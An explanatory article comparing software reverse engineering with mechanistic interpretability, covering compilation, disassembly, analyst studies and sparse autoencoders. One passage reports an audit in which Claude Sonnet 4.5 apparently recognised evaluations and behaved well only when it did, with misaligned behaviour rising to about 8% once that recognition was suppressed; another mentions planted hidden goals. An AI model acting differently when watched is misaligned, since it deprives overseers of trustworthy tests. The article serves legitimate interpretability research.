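# Software Reverse Engineering and Which of Its Methods Transfer to Neural Networks

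## What do a compiled program and a trained network have in common?

Software reverse engineering means working out, without access to the source code, what a program does. Analysts do it to study malware, to look for vulnerabilities in software they did not write, and to keep old systems running after the source is lost. They work from the binary, which is the program in the form the processor runs. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs, and its practitioners have from early on described it as reverse engineering applied to networks instead of programs.

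According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term, the researcher Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", and it first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. One of those articles, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021), compared a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions. Later that year, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) gave the first explicit definition, proposing to take networks apart "similar to how a programmer might try to reverse engineer complicated binaries". *Mechanistic?* notes that many recent papers use the term more loosely, for any inspection of a model's internals, so the label alone is poor evidence that a method does what a reverse engineer's method does.

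### From source code to binary

The following C function takes a number of parking hours and returns how many of them the driver must pay for.

```c
/* The first three hours are free. */
int billable(int hours) {
    if (hours > 3)
        return hours - 3;
    return 0;
}
```

A compiler turns this text into a binary. The manual of GCC, a widely used free compiler, divides the work into up to four stages. Preprocessing prepares the text and, as GCC's *Preprocessor Output* page describes, replaces every comment with spaces. Compilation proper translates the C into assembly code, a line-by-line notation for processor instructions. The assembler encodes those instructions as bytes in an object file, and the linker combines the object files into one executable. For the processor of an ordinary Linux PC, the function might come out as these eleven bytes, with the instructions they encode beside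 them:

```
31 C0       xor  eax, eax        put 0 in eax
83 FF 03    cmp  edi, 3          compare edi with 3
7E 03       jle  +3              if edi is 3 or less, skip 3 bytes
8D 47 FD    lea  eax, [rdi-3]    put edi minus 3 in eax
C3          ret                  return to the caller
```

`eax` and `edi` are registers, which are storage slots inside the processor. The function receives its argument in `edi` and returns its result in `eax`. (`rdi` is the same register as `edi` at its full width.) The byte `03` occurs twice, once as the three free hours and once as the distance of a jump. A reader can't tell these uses apart from the byte alone and has to know the instruction set, the published list of the processor's operations and their encodings.

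The first stage removed the comment. Compilation proper removed the name `hours`, which survives only if the compiler also writes optional debugging information. The function's name usually stays in a symbol table until somebody runs `strip`, which "discards all symbols from object files" (Linux manual page *strip(1)*) and produces a stripped binary. The `if` has become a comparison and a jump. Types leave only traces, such as the jump instruction `jle`, which is for signed numbers and so hints that `hours` could have been negative.

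*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of source-code recovery with language models, adds custom data structures and class hierarchies to the list of what compilation loses. Optimising compilers also rearrange the logic by unrolling loops, copying the bodies of small functions into their callers and deleting code that has no effect. Many different source texts can therefore compile to the same binary. For example, `return hours > 3 ? hours - 3 : 0;` might have produced the same eleven bytes, and no tool can tell from those bytes which version was the original.

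### The same function as a neuron

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with a single input $x$, weight 1 and bias −3:

$$\text{ReLU}(1 \cdot x - 3) = \max(0,\ x - 3)$$

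For an input of 5, the sum is 2 and the output is 2. For an input of 2, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. The neuron gives the same answer as the C function for every whole number of hours that the function accepts. It also handles four and a half hours, which the C function cannot.

The neuron's whole "program" is a weight of 1 and a bias of −3, and neither number encodes a test. The binary performs the test with two explicit instructions, `cmp` and `jle`, while the neuron uses ReLU, which is part of the fixed design shared by every neuron in the layer. The pair of numbers is also not unique, since a neuron with weight 2 and bias −6, followed by a connection that halves its output, computes the same function.

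### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments.

In GPT-2 Small, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The embedding turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that each of the twelve layers reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the final vector at each position into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

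Each layer consists of an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Attention heads move information from one position to another, and no other component does. Elhage and colleagues write a head's work in three steps. From the residual vector $x_j$ at each position the head computes a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. It mixes these with weightings $A_{ij}$ that express how much position $i$ attends to position $j$:

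$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The head then adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The weightings depend on the text because the head computes them by comparing vectors from the two positions, using two more matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Which positions a head attends to is therefore separable from what information it copies from them. GPT-2 Small has twelve heads in each layer, and none of them can attend to later positions in the text.

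The MLP processes each position separately. One matrix maps the 768 numbers onto 3,072 neurons, each neuron applies its activation function (in GPT-2, a smoothed relative of ReLU), and a second matrix maps the results back to 768 numbers for the residual stream. Each neuron is the parking neuron with 768 inputs instead of one. The twelve layers have 36,864 of these neurons in total.

A network's parameters are its weights and biases, which stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the values it computes at internal points for a particular input, and they change with every prompt. A researcher who has the model can see every parameter and activation. The difficulty, as Voss and colleagues put it, is finding out what the values represent.

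A feature is a property of the input or computation that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of features and the weighted edges between them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for instance, a neuron that responds to cars draws on neurons that respond to windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, using directions that overlap. Nanda considers superposition close to unavoidable in GPT-2's residual stream, because the model has to distinguish 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions.

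### Olah's table of correspondences

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note Olah published in June 2022, gives the fullest statement of the analogy. It pairs reverse engineering with mechanistic interpretability and matches their objects one by one. The right-hand column below fills in the parking example.

| Ordinary program | Neural network | The parking example |
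|---|---|---|
| Program binary | Network parameters | Eleven bytes; the numbers 1 and −3 |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture | A PC processor; "multiply, add, apply ReLU" |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation, activations | Contents of `edi` and `eax`; the neuron's input and output |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | `edi`, which holds the hours; the neuron that holds the billable hours |

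Olah uses the table to answer an objection to any attempt at understanding a large network. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality, so nobody can understand the network by going through its output for every input. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts.

Some researchers avoid the problem by studying toy networks with few inputs, and others explain a network's behaviour only near one example. A third proposal, which Olah says he once favoured, is to study only the inputs that really occur. He now doubts that this shrinks the input space enough, because in any natural photograph an arbitrary object could enter the frame from any side, and each such possibility adds a dimension.

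Reverse engineers get past the same curse by reading the code. The function `billable` accepts 4,294,967,296 different integers, but someone who reads its five instructions knows what it returns for every one. Code is a finite description whose length does not grow with the number of inputs, and Olah argues that the same is true of a network's parameters. A network may have hundreds of billions of parameters, but a compiled operating system is also very large, and people do eventually understand such programs.

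The argument establishes that there is a finite text to read, but Olah points out that reading it also requires knowing what its variables represent. An instruction such as `y = x + 5` means nothing until one knows what `x` and `y` stand for, so the analyst of a binary must divide memory into variables and find a meaning for each. Memory, like a network's activations, is a high-dimensional space, and it is manageable only because it divides into pieces that one can think about separately. Activations would have to divide in the same way. (In a few special cases, such as transformers without MLP layers, researchers can avoid the problem by describing everything mathematically in terms of inputs and outputs.) Olah therefore concludes that finding interpretable features is "arguably" the central task of the field, ahead of finding modules. Although a program written as one giant function would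 be hard to follow, the program he calls terrifying is one whose memory does not divide into coherent variables.

Everything else therefore depends on the last row of the table, which is also the least well defined. A variable in a C program is whatever the programmer declared, but Olah admits that he has no satisfactory definition of a feature. Defining it as "a property that humans can articulate" excludes features that humans do not understand. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since a detector for cars and cats together would be as much a feature as a detector for cars. He leans towards "the independent units a representation decomposes into", which assumes that the representation does decompose into such units.

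### No source code in the middle

In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that the analogy first fails in how the two are made. Programmers start from a design, write source code and compile it, whereas training goes straight from an objective to parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle." An optimiser measures the network's error on a batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

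The analyst of a binary, like the interpretability researcher, has no source code. Kohli and colleagues do not aim to recover the original, because different source programs can compile to the same binary. They want a decompiler to produce a readable program that behaves the same, and an interpretability researcher could adopt that aim unchanged. But the analyst knows that a readable version of the binary once existed, because somebody wrote it, with variables and functions that made sense to a person. Nobody has such an assurance about a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers recognised only in retrospect. It is encouraging that the algorithm turned out to be readable, but nobody would have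 thought to look for it.

The components that engineers designed also don't match the network's functional parts. Sharkey and colleagues observe that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread across several layers. Comparing weights with instructions needs care too, because the compiler needed each instruction in `billable` to reproduce the source, while a weight may be a by-product of training. When Voss and colleagues chose which of a neuron's many connections to examine, they generally took the largest, and said they did not know how much the small ones contributed. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, examines virtual weights, the effective connections between components in different layers, which are calculated by multiplying the components' matrices together.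 Judged by their effect on the training loss, both helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every magnitude, so a researcher who selects by size can miss the ones that implement an important circuit.

An ordinary trained network has no source code, so researchers also have no known answer to check their analysis against. A decompiler's developer can compile a program whose source is available, run the decompiler on the binary, and compare the output with the source. Kohli and colleagues evaluated existing systems on 45,000 samples with known sources. To have a known answer for a network, researchers have to build a special one around a known algorithm.

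Olah objects to describing interpretability as either trivial or impossible. He suspects that any interesting neural network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel would be for someone who knew nothing about it, though he says he does not know much about reverse engineering ordinary software.

### When does a method transfer?

Sharkey and colleagues divide all reverse engineering, whether of an engine, software or a network, into three steps: break the object into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. The two fields correspond at this general level, but whether a particular software method transfers depends on whether its counterpart for networks can be used to answer the same question, with a comparable guarantee and comparable effort.

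This question comes first because tools with similar names can do different jobs. A disassembler determines which operation a group of bytes encodes. A tool that finds the inputs on which a neuron responds most strongly may be just as useful, but it doesn't determine which operation the neuron performs.

The largest difference in guarantees is between methods that read a system and methods that run it. Reading the five instructions of `billable` covers all four billion inputs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods need activations from runs or some other access to internal states. An observation made on a thousand prompts covers only those prompts unless some further argument extends it. In the paper's experiments, a language model receives only the weights, written out as text, which the paper describes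 as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes a much stricter standard. It sets out axioms for when an interpretation of a network is correct, and the two most demanding involve compiling the interpretation back into a network. The strong version requires the compiled network to have the same structure and parameters as the original, while the weak version requires only the same architecture. Both are hard to establish in practice, and the paper leaves them for future work.

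A method that analysts apply to every function in a program is less practical on a network if each behaviour takes a research project to analyse. Some interpretability methods also require researchers to train a second network first, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few readable directions.

A counterpart is a working analogue if it meets all three conditions. It is a partial analogue if it does only part of the job, or does all of it but with a weaker guarantee or much more effort. If interpretability has no way to answer the analyst's question, there is no analogue.

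## How do binary analysts actually work?

Program files can run to hundreds of megabytes, and analysts read only a small part of them. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) studied how they choose that part by observing sixteen reverse engineers as they retraced a recent piece of work. Each participant had at least three years' experience and picked the program, which might be malware, router firmware, an ordinary application or (in three cases) a practice exercise. Nearly all shared their screens and repeated their original steps while an interviewer asked about their reasons. Sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, while the original analyses had taken from several hours to weeks.

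People who retrace their steps may leave out the dead ends. The paper also warns that participants may have habits they didn't mention, so its counts give only a rough idea of how common each habit is.

### Overview, scanning and experiments

None of the sixteen analysts knew in advance how their program was organised, and they started by looking for an overview. Fifteen listed the program's strings (readable text stored in the file) and its API calls (calls to operating system or library functions). Seven also ran the program to see what it did. Some analysts skip this phase and go straight to the main function when it is obvious where the interesting behaviour starts.

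The overview gives the analyst a shortlist of functions. In the second phase, which Votipka and colleagues call sub-component scanning, the analyst skims these functions for beacons, patterns that let an analyst guess what a piece of code does without reading it line by line. One malware analyst found a function containing the addresses of several well-known websites, calls that open network connections, and a check for a non-zero result. He had seen this combination before and concluded that the malware was testing whether it had internet access. Strings and API calls were the most common beacons, but thirteen participants also used the shape of the control flow. An analyst of router firmware saw one variable compared with a long list of constants and guessed that the code was working out which product it was running on. Programmers who read source code rely less on beacons because they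 have meaningful names to guide them.

In the third phase, focused experimentation, analysts answer the specific questions they raised while scanning. Thirteen participants ran the program under chosen conditions, and twelve used a debugger, a tool that halts a program at a chosen point and shows the contents of its memory. Analysts also test guesses by comparing the code with a known implementation. One analyst who suspected that some malware used Blowfish, a published encryption algorithm, downloaded an open-source version and ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the outputs matched. Analysts use the answers when they return to scanning, and they alternate between the two phases until they settle the original question.

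Analysts therefore use mostly static methods in the first two phases and mostly dynamic methods in the third. They usually depart from this pattern for practical reasons. One participant stayed with static analysis because his program came from a cheap camera and would have taken a long time to set up on a computer. Analysts also read line by line when only a few lines matter, but the researchers never saw anyone read more than fifty lines this way.

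Close reading can settle questions that running the program cannot. One participant wanted to know whether a function could ever return without writing to a certain variable, because the calling code would then read undefined memory. He traced every path through the function, starting from the end. Each path either wrote to the variable or returned −1, and the caller exits on −1 before it reads the variable. By reading one small part of the program completely, he established that the flaw could not occur on any input.

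### What separates experts from novices

Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, in *RE-Mind* (2022), measured how long analysts look at each piece of code, which interviews cannot show. They used an online disassembler that blurred everything except the basic block under the mouse pointer. (A basic block is a straight run of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle.) Seventy-two people, 39 novices and 33 experts, spent a total of 16,325 minutes on two stripped binaries compiled from 146 and 207 lines of C. For each binary, they had to work out which input would make the program print a success message, without a debugger or decompiler. One program printed the message when a third client connected to a server.

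Experts needed 92 minutes on average for both tasks and novices needed 340. This difference is partly circular, because the researchers used solving time to form the groups. They set the cutoff at 172 minutes, the time of the slowest participant who claimed to reverse engineer often or usually, and counted everyone faster as an expert.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks never looked at, out of 155 (median) | 24 | 6 |
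| Blocks dismissed after one look of under two seconds | about 22% | 7% |
| Total visits to blocks (average) | 1,368 | 4,326 |

Only 94 of the 155 blocks were on the path to a solution. Experts and novices both spent about a second and a half on a block when they first saw it. Experts could often discard the block then, whereas novices kept coming back to it. Mantovani and colleagues conclude that recognising and ignoring irrelevant code was one of the main skills that distinguished the experts. The order in which people explored the functions made no measurable difference to their speed, although only novices went through the functions one by one regardless of how they were connected.

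One result seems to contradict the interviews. Only 36% of the experts had looked at 70% of the code by the time they were 30% of the way through, compared with 69% of the novices, and the fastest experts made no preliminary survey. This is probably because a 200-line program hardly needs an overview, and Mantovani and colleagues expect surveys to be more common on larger programs. The blurred display also made it harder to glance around the code than in an ordinary tool.

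### Guess, localise, zoom in

Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering, described his way of working in a call with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. According to Nanda's notes, published in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, trying to reverse engineer a whole program is usually a waste of time. Analysts start with strong expectations about how someone would write such a program. They then look for the few pieces of evidence that will narrow the possibilities, and translate as few instructions as they can. Yona prefers to think in terms of C code rather than registers, because he wants to reconstruct what the programmer had in mind, and the compiler adds a lot of irrelevant detail.

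His example of localising is finding the serial-number check in Photoshop. A wrong serial number makes a pop-up window appear, and Windows programs can show one by calling a system function named `MessageBoxA`. The analyst sets a breakpoint (an instruction to the debugger to halt the program) at every place where the program creates a pop-up, types in a wrong number and sees which breakpoint triggers. The debugger can then display the call stack, the chain of functions that led to this point. The check is probably in one of them, which narrows the search from an enormous file to a handful of functions without the analyst having to read the rest.

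One analyst whom Votipka and colleagues observed did nearly the same thing with static tools. He saw a pop-up message that he was using the free version of a program, so he searched the disassembled code for the message's text, expecting to find the licence check nearby.

A single clue is rarely enough to identify what a block of code does. If a block receives data from the part of a program that loads images, that is weak evidence that it decompresses images. If it also does a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is unusual in most other code, decompression becomes very likely. Yona told Nanda that neural networks differ most from software in their representations. Programs represent their inputs in standard, well-known ways, whereas a network's representations are hard to find.

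Analysts can work this way because software has already done much of the analysis. When an analyst opens a binary in IDA, Ghidra or Binary Ninja, the main tools in the field, the tool first runs an automatic analysis that can take hours on a large file. It builds graphs of the control flow and data flow, infers types where it can, and produces C-like code. This automatic analysis took decades of research and engineering to develop, and manual analysis of large programs would hardly be feasible without it. The interview participants depended on such tools even for simple steps. They listed strings inside a disassembler, where a few clicks lead to the code that uses each string, and none used the separate command-line program that only prints the list.

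Guessing well also takes training. According to Yona, an analyst must first understand registers and loops, but a common mistake is to stop there and never learn to work from the top down. An expert's quick judgement comes after a period of slow, rigorous work, and a beginner who skips that period has nothing to base guesses on. Nanda took the same view of his own field, interpretability, where he thought researchers were still mostly building their intuitions by studying small systems in detail.

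### Analysts with language models

If experts are fast because they recognise patterns, a language model that recognises patterns for the user should help novices most. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decompiling the Synergy*, after surveying 153 practitioners who had used language models for reverse engineering. About a quarter called the models highly advantageous, and two thirds found them occasionally useful.

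In the experiment, 24 novices and 24 experts each used IDA Pro to analyse two programs of somewhat over 400 lines. They could use a language model on one of the two, chosen at random, for tasks such as summarising a function, renaming its variables or looking for vulnerabilities. Participants then wrote up how to obtain a secret file from each program, and two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8. The rate of understanding was this score divided by the minutes spent.

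With a model's help, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, from roughly 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate, which hardly changed. Because the rate combines speed and understanding, the gain doesn't mean that novices understood twice as much.

The models were most useful on standard algorithms. Experts analyzed four such functions, including a Base64 decoder and a common sorting routine, up to 2.4 times faster with a model. But on two functions that implemented custom logic, they took more than three times as long with a model as without one. This may be because published algorithms have known beacons and probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

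Basque and colleagues also documented some harms:

- Three participants reported a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets input overwrite neighbouring memory) that did not exist. In each case the model had suggested it, and the participant had spent more than twice the average time on the function concerned.
- People who used the vulnerability finder more tended to understand the program less well.
- Participants with a model ended up with many more names, types and comments, but the ones that the model had written showed no correlation with understanding. Those that people added themselves did.

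The last result suggests that analysts learn something by working out a name themselves that they don't learn when they are given the name. But it is only a correlation, and people who understand a program better will also find it easier to name things. The most successful participants asked for a summary when they first opened a function and then continued on their own. These results apply to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, and to analysts who were not allowed to run the program.

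### How much of a system does one need to understand?

The opposite of Yona's approach is to reconstruct everything. In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) ran a 24-hour competition in which players had to write source code that compiled to exactly the instructions in a given binary. They collected 35,530 submissions for 23 programs. Ninety-one of the 188 people who submitted anything matched at least one program exactly, and between them they matched all but one of the programs.

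Complete reconstruction is therefore possible, at least for programs that average about 65 lines and still contain their function names, but it is laborious. Players edited about five lines at a time, usually within one function, to test a guess about how the original author had written it. Those who succeeded spent about 70% of their time getting the program to behave correctly and the rest getting the compiler to produce identical instructions.

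Burk and colleagues regard looking for vulnerabilities as the same activity as ordinary reverse engineering. In their view, the analyst can ignore most of the program but needs extremely precise knowledge of the few places where the flaw might be. One participant, for example, checked every path through a single function.

Before his call with Yona, Nanda had assumed that reverse engineers aimed to recover the complete source code, and he was surprised to learn that they rarely do. He drew up a plan for studying neural networks in a similar way. Researchers would pick a behaviour, train a small model that shows it, and study how that model works. They would then look for the same patterns in the real network and treat any matches as suggestive evidence. The plan needs a tool that can search a large network for a known pattern, much as automatic analysis does for binaries.

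Part of the field has since moved away from complete reverse engineering. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said he no longer expected interpretability to achieve it. Later that year, his team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a specific safety problem, chooses a measurable task on current models as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research area.

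The team gives several reasons. Sparse autoencoders still leave a substantial error when they reconstruct a network's activations, and the team sees no sign of the error going away. Also, when researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes the effect of the intervention hard to interpret. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that they are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that a researcher with a specific question usually does better with a dataset built for it. Sparse autoencoders would therefore belong to the analysts' overview phase, though they are less reliable than a list of strings, which the tool copies directly from the file.

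The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to zero, apparently because it could recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

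Like reverse engineers, Anthropic's researchers had a definite question and ignored most of the system. But an analyst who finds the serial-number check can read it and say exactly which numbers it accepts. Although Anthropic's researchers could change the model's behaviour, they had, as the DeepMind team acknowledges, a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside it. The analysts' workflow therefore carries over only partly to interpretability, where researchers can guess and localise but often cannot read precisely what they find.

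Not everybody agrees that the field should lower its ambitions. In a reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that promised results within ten years. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team does not want ambitious reverse engineering to stop and cannot rule out that it will succeed with more time and investment. The team sees the pursuit of complete understanding as one of several approaches that might work, and would judge it by its results on practical tasks.

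The examples of Newton and Darwin show that undirected research sometimes leads to enormous discoveries, but they are little evidence of how often it does. A stronger argument for completeness is that a safety auditor may want to know that a model has no hidden goal of any kind. Binary analysts usually want to find something in particular, so they can stop once they find it and leave most of the binary unread. Researchers can practise searching for hidden goals on models in which colleagues have planted one, as the DeepMind team recommends. Finding the planted goal shows that a method can work, but when a search finds nothing in an ordinary model, the auditor may have looked in the wrong place.

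## Does a neural network have anything like an instruction set?

An analyst can't read a binary without knowing where each instruction starts. PC processors use the x86 instruction set, in which an instruction can take up anything from 1 to 15 bytes, and no marker separates one from the next. Take the six bytes `B8 01 00 00 00 C3`. Read from the first byte, they are a complete function that returns 1:

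```
B8 01 00 00 00    mov  eax, 1         put 1 in eax
C3                ret                 return to the caller
```

Read from the second byte, they are a different program, which changes memory and returns whatever was in `eax` before:

```
01 00             add  [rax], eax     add eax to the number stored at address rax
00 00             add  [rax], al      add the lowest byte of eax to the byte there
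C3                ret                 return to the caller
```

Both readings are valid. Starting from the third byte, `C3` is part of an addition instead of a return. The instruction set fixes what the bytes mean once the starting point is known, but the disassembler has to find that point. Compilers make this harder by storing data, such as tables of jump addresses, among the code.

### Linear sweep and recursive descent

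Disassemblers find instructions in two ways. A linear sweep starts at the beginning of a code region and decodes one instruction after another, moving forward by each instruction's length, until it reaches the end. If the bytes don't form a valid instruction, the common tool objdump skips one byte and tries again. A sweep covers the whole region, but it also decodes any data there as if it were code. It can then resume decoding real code from the middle of an instruction. On x86 it usually realigns with the real instruction boundaries soon afterward, as the two readings above align at `C3`, but the listing is wrong up to that point.

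Recursive descent finds code by following the program's jumps and calls. The disassembler keeps a list of known code addresses, which starts with the program's entry point and any functions named in the symbol table. It takes an address from the list and decodes from there, adding the target of each jump and call to the list. At a conditional jump, it follows both branches. At a return, it stops decoding and takes the next address, and it finishes when the list is empty. Because it decodes only code that the program can reach, it avoids most data. But some jumps are indirect, so the program computes their targets while it runs, and no general method can determine these targets in advance.

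Pure recursive descent therefore misses a lot of code, 49.35% on average in tests by Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020). For *All You Ever Wanted to Know About x86/x64 Binary Disassembly*, they read the source code of nine open-source tools and ran the tools on 3,788 Linux and Windows binaries, for which they had recorded the correct answers during compilation.

The tools use heuristics to find code in the gaps. All five that use recursive descent search the remaining bytes for patterns that typically open or close a function. This identifies 17.36% of all functions and, since each one is a new starting point, increases code coverage by 31.55%. The tool angr also sweeps the gaps linearly, which adds about 8.20% but decodes some data as instructions. Ghidra gains 4.33% by decoding at addresses that other parts of the program appear to refer to, though some of these apparent references are not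 real. Pang and colleagues conclude that the tools would be of little practical use for many tasks without such heuristics, although no heuristic guarantees a correct result.

An analyst without source code can still catch some disassembly errors. TraceBin, a tool from Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues' *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025), runs the program and records every distinct instruction that the processor executes. Any disagreement between this record and a disassembler's listing is an error in the listing, but TraceBin cannot check code that never ran. It found many errors in widely used disassemblers, including on closed-source programs, which earlier evaluations could not use because they needed the source. Wijayadi and colleagues also showed that an attacker could hide a planted vulnerability in code that a disassembler overlooks.

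So disassemblers make mistakes, but there is a right answer, and the processor reveals part of it every time the program runs.

### The same function in different coordinates

Neural networks don't have this problem. A network's file lists every matrix with its name and shape, and the accompanying model code gives the order of the operations, so anyone can write out every multiplication and addition in GPT-2 Small without heuristics. Disassembly involves more than recovering the operations, but that part is easier for networks than for binaries.

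But the instruction `cmp edi, 3` acts on one register, which holds the number of hours. An operation in GPT-2 acts on a vector of 768 numbers, which may not represent anything on their own.

A network with only two numbers in its hidden layer is enough to show why. Suppose a car park charges 5 per hour and 10 per night. The hidden layer of the network holds the hours $a$ and the nights $b$, and the output layer multiplies them by the weights (5, 10), so the bill is $5a + 10b$. Now rotate the hidden vector by about 53 degrees, using the matrix

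$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden layer then holds $0.6a - 0.8b$ and $0.8a + 0.6b$. To compensate, change the output weights from (5, 10) to (−5, 10):

$$-5\,(0.6a - 0.8b) + 10\,(0.8a + 0.6b) = 5a + 10b$$

For a stay of two hours and one night, the first network's hidden layer holds 2 and 1, and the second network's holds 0.4 and 2.2. Both charge 20. The two networks agree on every possible stay, and a different angle would give yet another network that does the same. In general, if $W_1$ writes the hidden vector and $W_2$ reads it, then

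$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 R^{-1})(R\,W_1)$$

for any invertible matrix $R$. A researcher who is handed the second network and asks what its first hidden number means will find no good answer, although the network does keep track of hours and nights.

Nonlinear operations restrict this freedom. ReLU treats each coordinate separately, so rotating before it is not the same as rotating after it. For example, ReLU leaves the vector (1, 2) unchanged. If we first rotate the vector to (−1, 2), ReLU turns it into (0, 2), and rotating back gives (1.6, 1.2). Between a layer of ReLU neurons and the next matrix, we can still reorder or rescale the neurons, as in the parking example, but general rotations change the function. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out certain axes. These axes are a reasonable place to start looking for meaning.

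The residual stream's coordinates can be changed much more freely. Attention and MLP parts read from and write to the stream through matrices, so only the normalisation step before each read limits the possible changes. GPT-2's version subtracts the average of the stream's 768 numbers and then divides by their spread. The division rules out uneven stretching but allows any rotation, because rotations preserve length. Subtracting the average singles out only the direction in which all coordinates are equal. (The step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, but the next matrix can absorb these constants.) An enormous number of rotations remain, and each gives a network with different weights and identical outputs.

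A privileged basis doesn't guarantee meaningful axes, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore have to use other evidence to find the meaningful directions.

### Choosing a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for this, look for directions that make the activations simple to describe. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder uses this list to rebuild the vector:

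$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The entries of $z$ give how much of each direction to add. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\,\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, and it pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. TopK autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. The decoder's columns usually have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns, without making the description simpler.

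The sparsity term can undo the rotation in the car park. Suppose most customers pay for either hours or nights, but not both. After the rotation, a stay of two hours is the vector (1.2, 1.6), which has a sparsity penalty of 2.8 if the dictionary consists of the two axes. If the dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), the same stay is 2 times that direction, and the penalty is only 2. The rotation mapped hours to this direction, so the autoencoder recovers them without anyone specifying the direction in advance. But if every night came with exactly two hours, a single direction would describe all stays, and the sparsity term would not favor separating hours from nights.

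Researchers choose the layer, the training text, the sparsity and the size of the dictionary, and training finds the directions from a random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, or 32 for each dimension. Nobody knows the right number, and the choice affects the result. In a larger dictionary, several narrow features often replace one broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. In feature absorption, a narrow feature responds in place of a broad one in some cases. For example, a feature for words that start with L might not respond to "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word.

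### Do two runs find the same units?

If the directions belong to the network, an autoencoder trained from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They matched the features in the two dictionaries by encoder direction and again by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, but only 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features.

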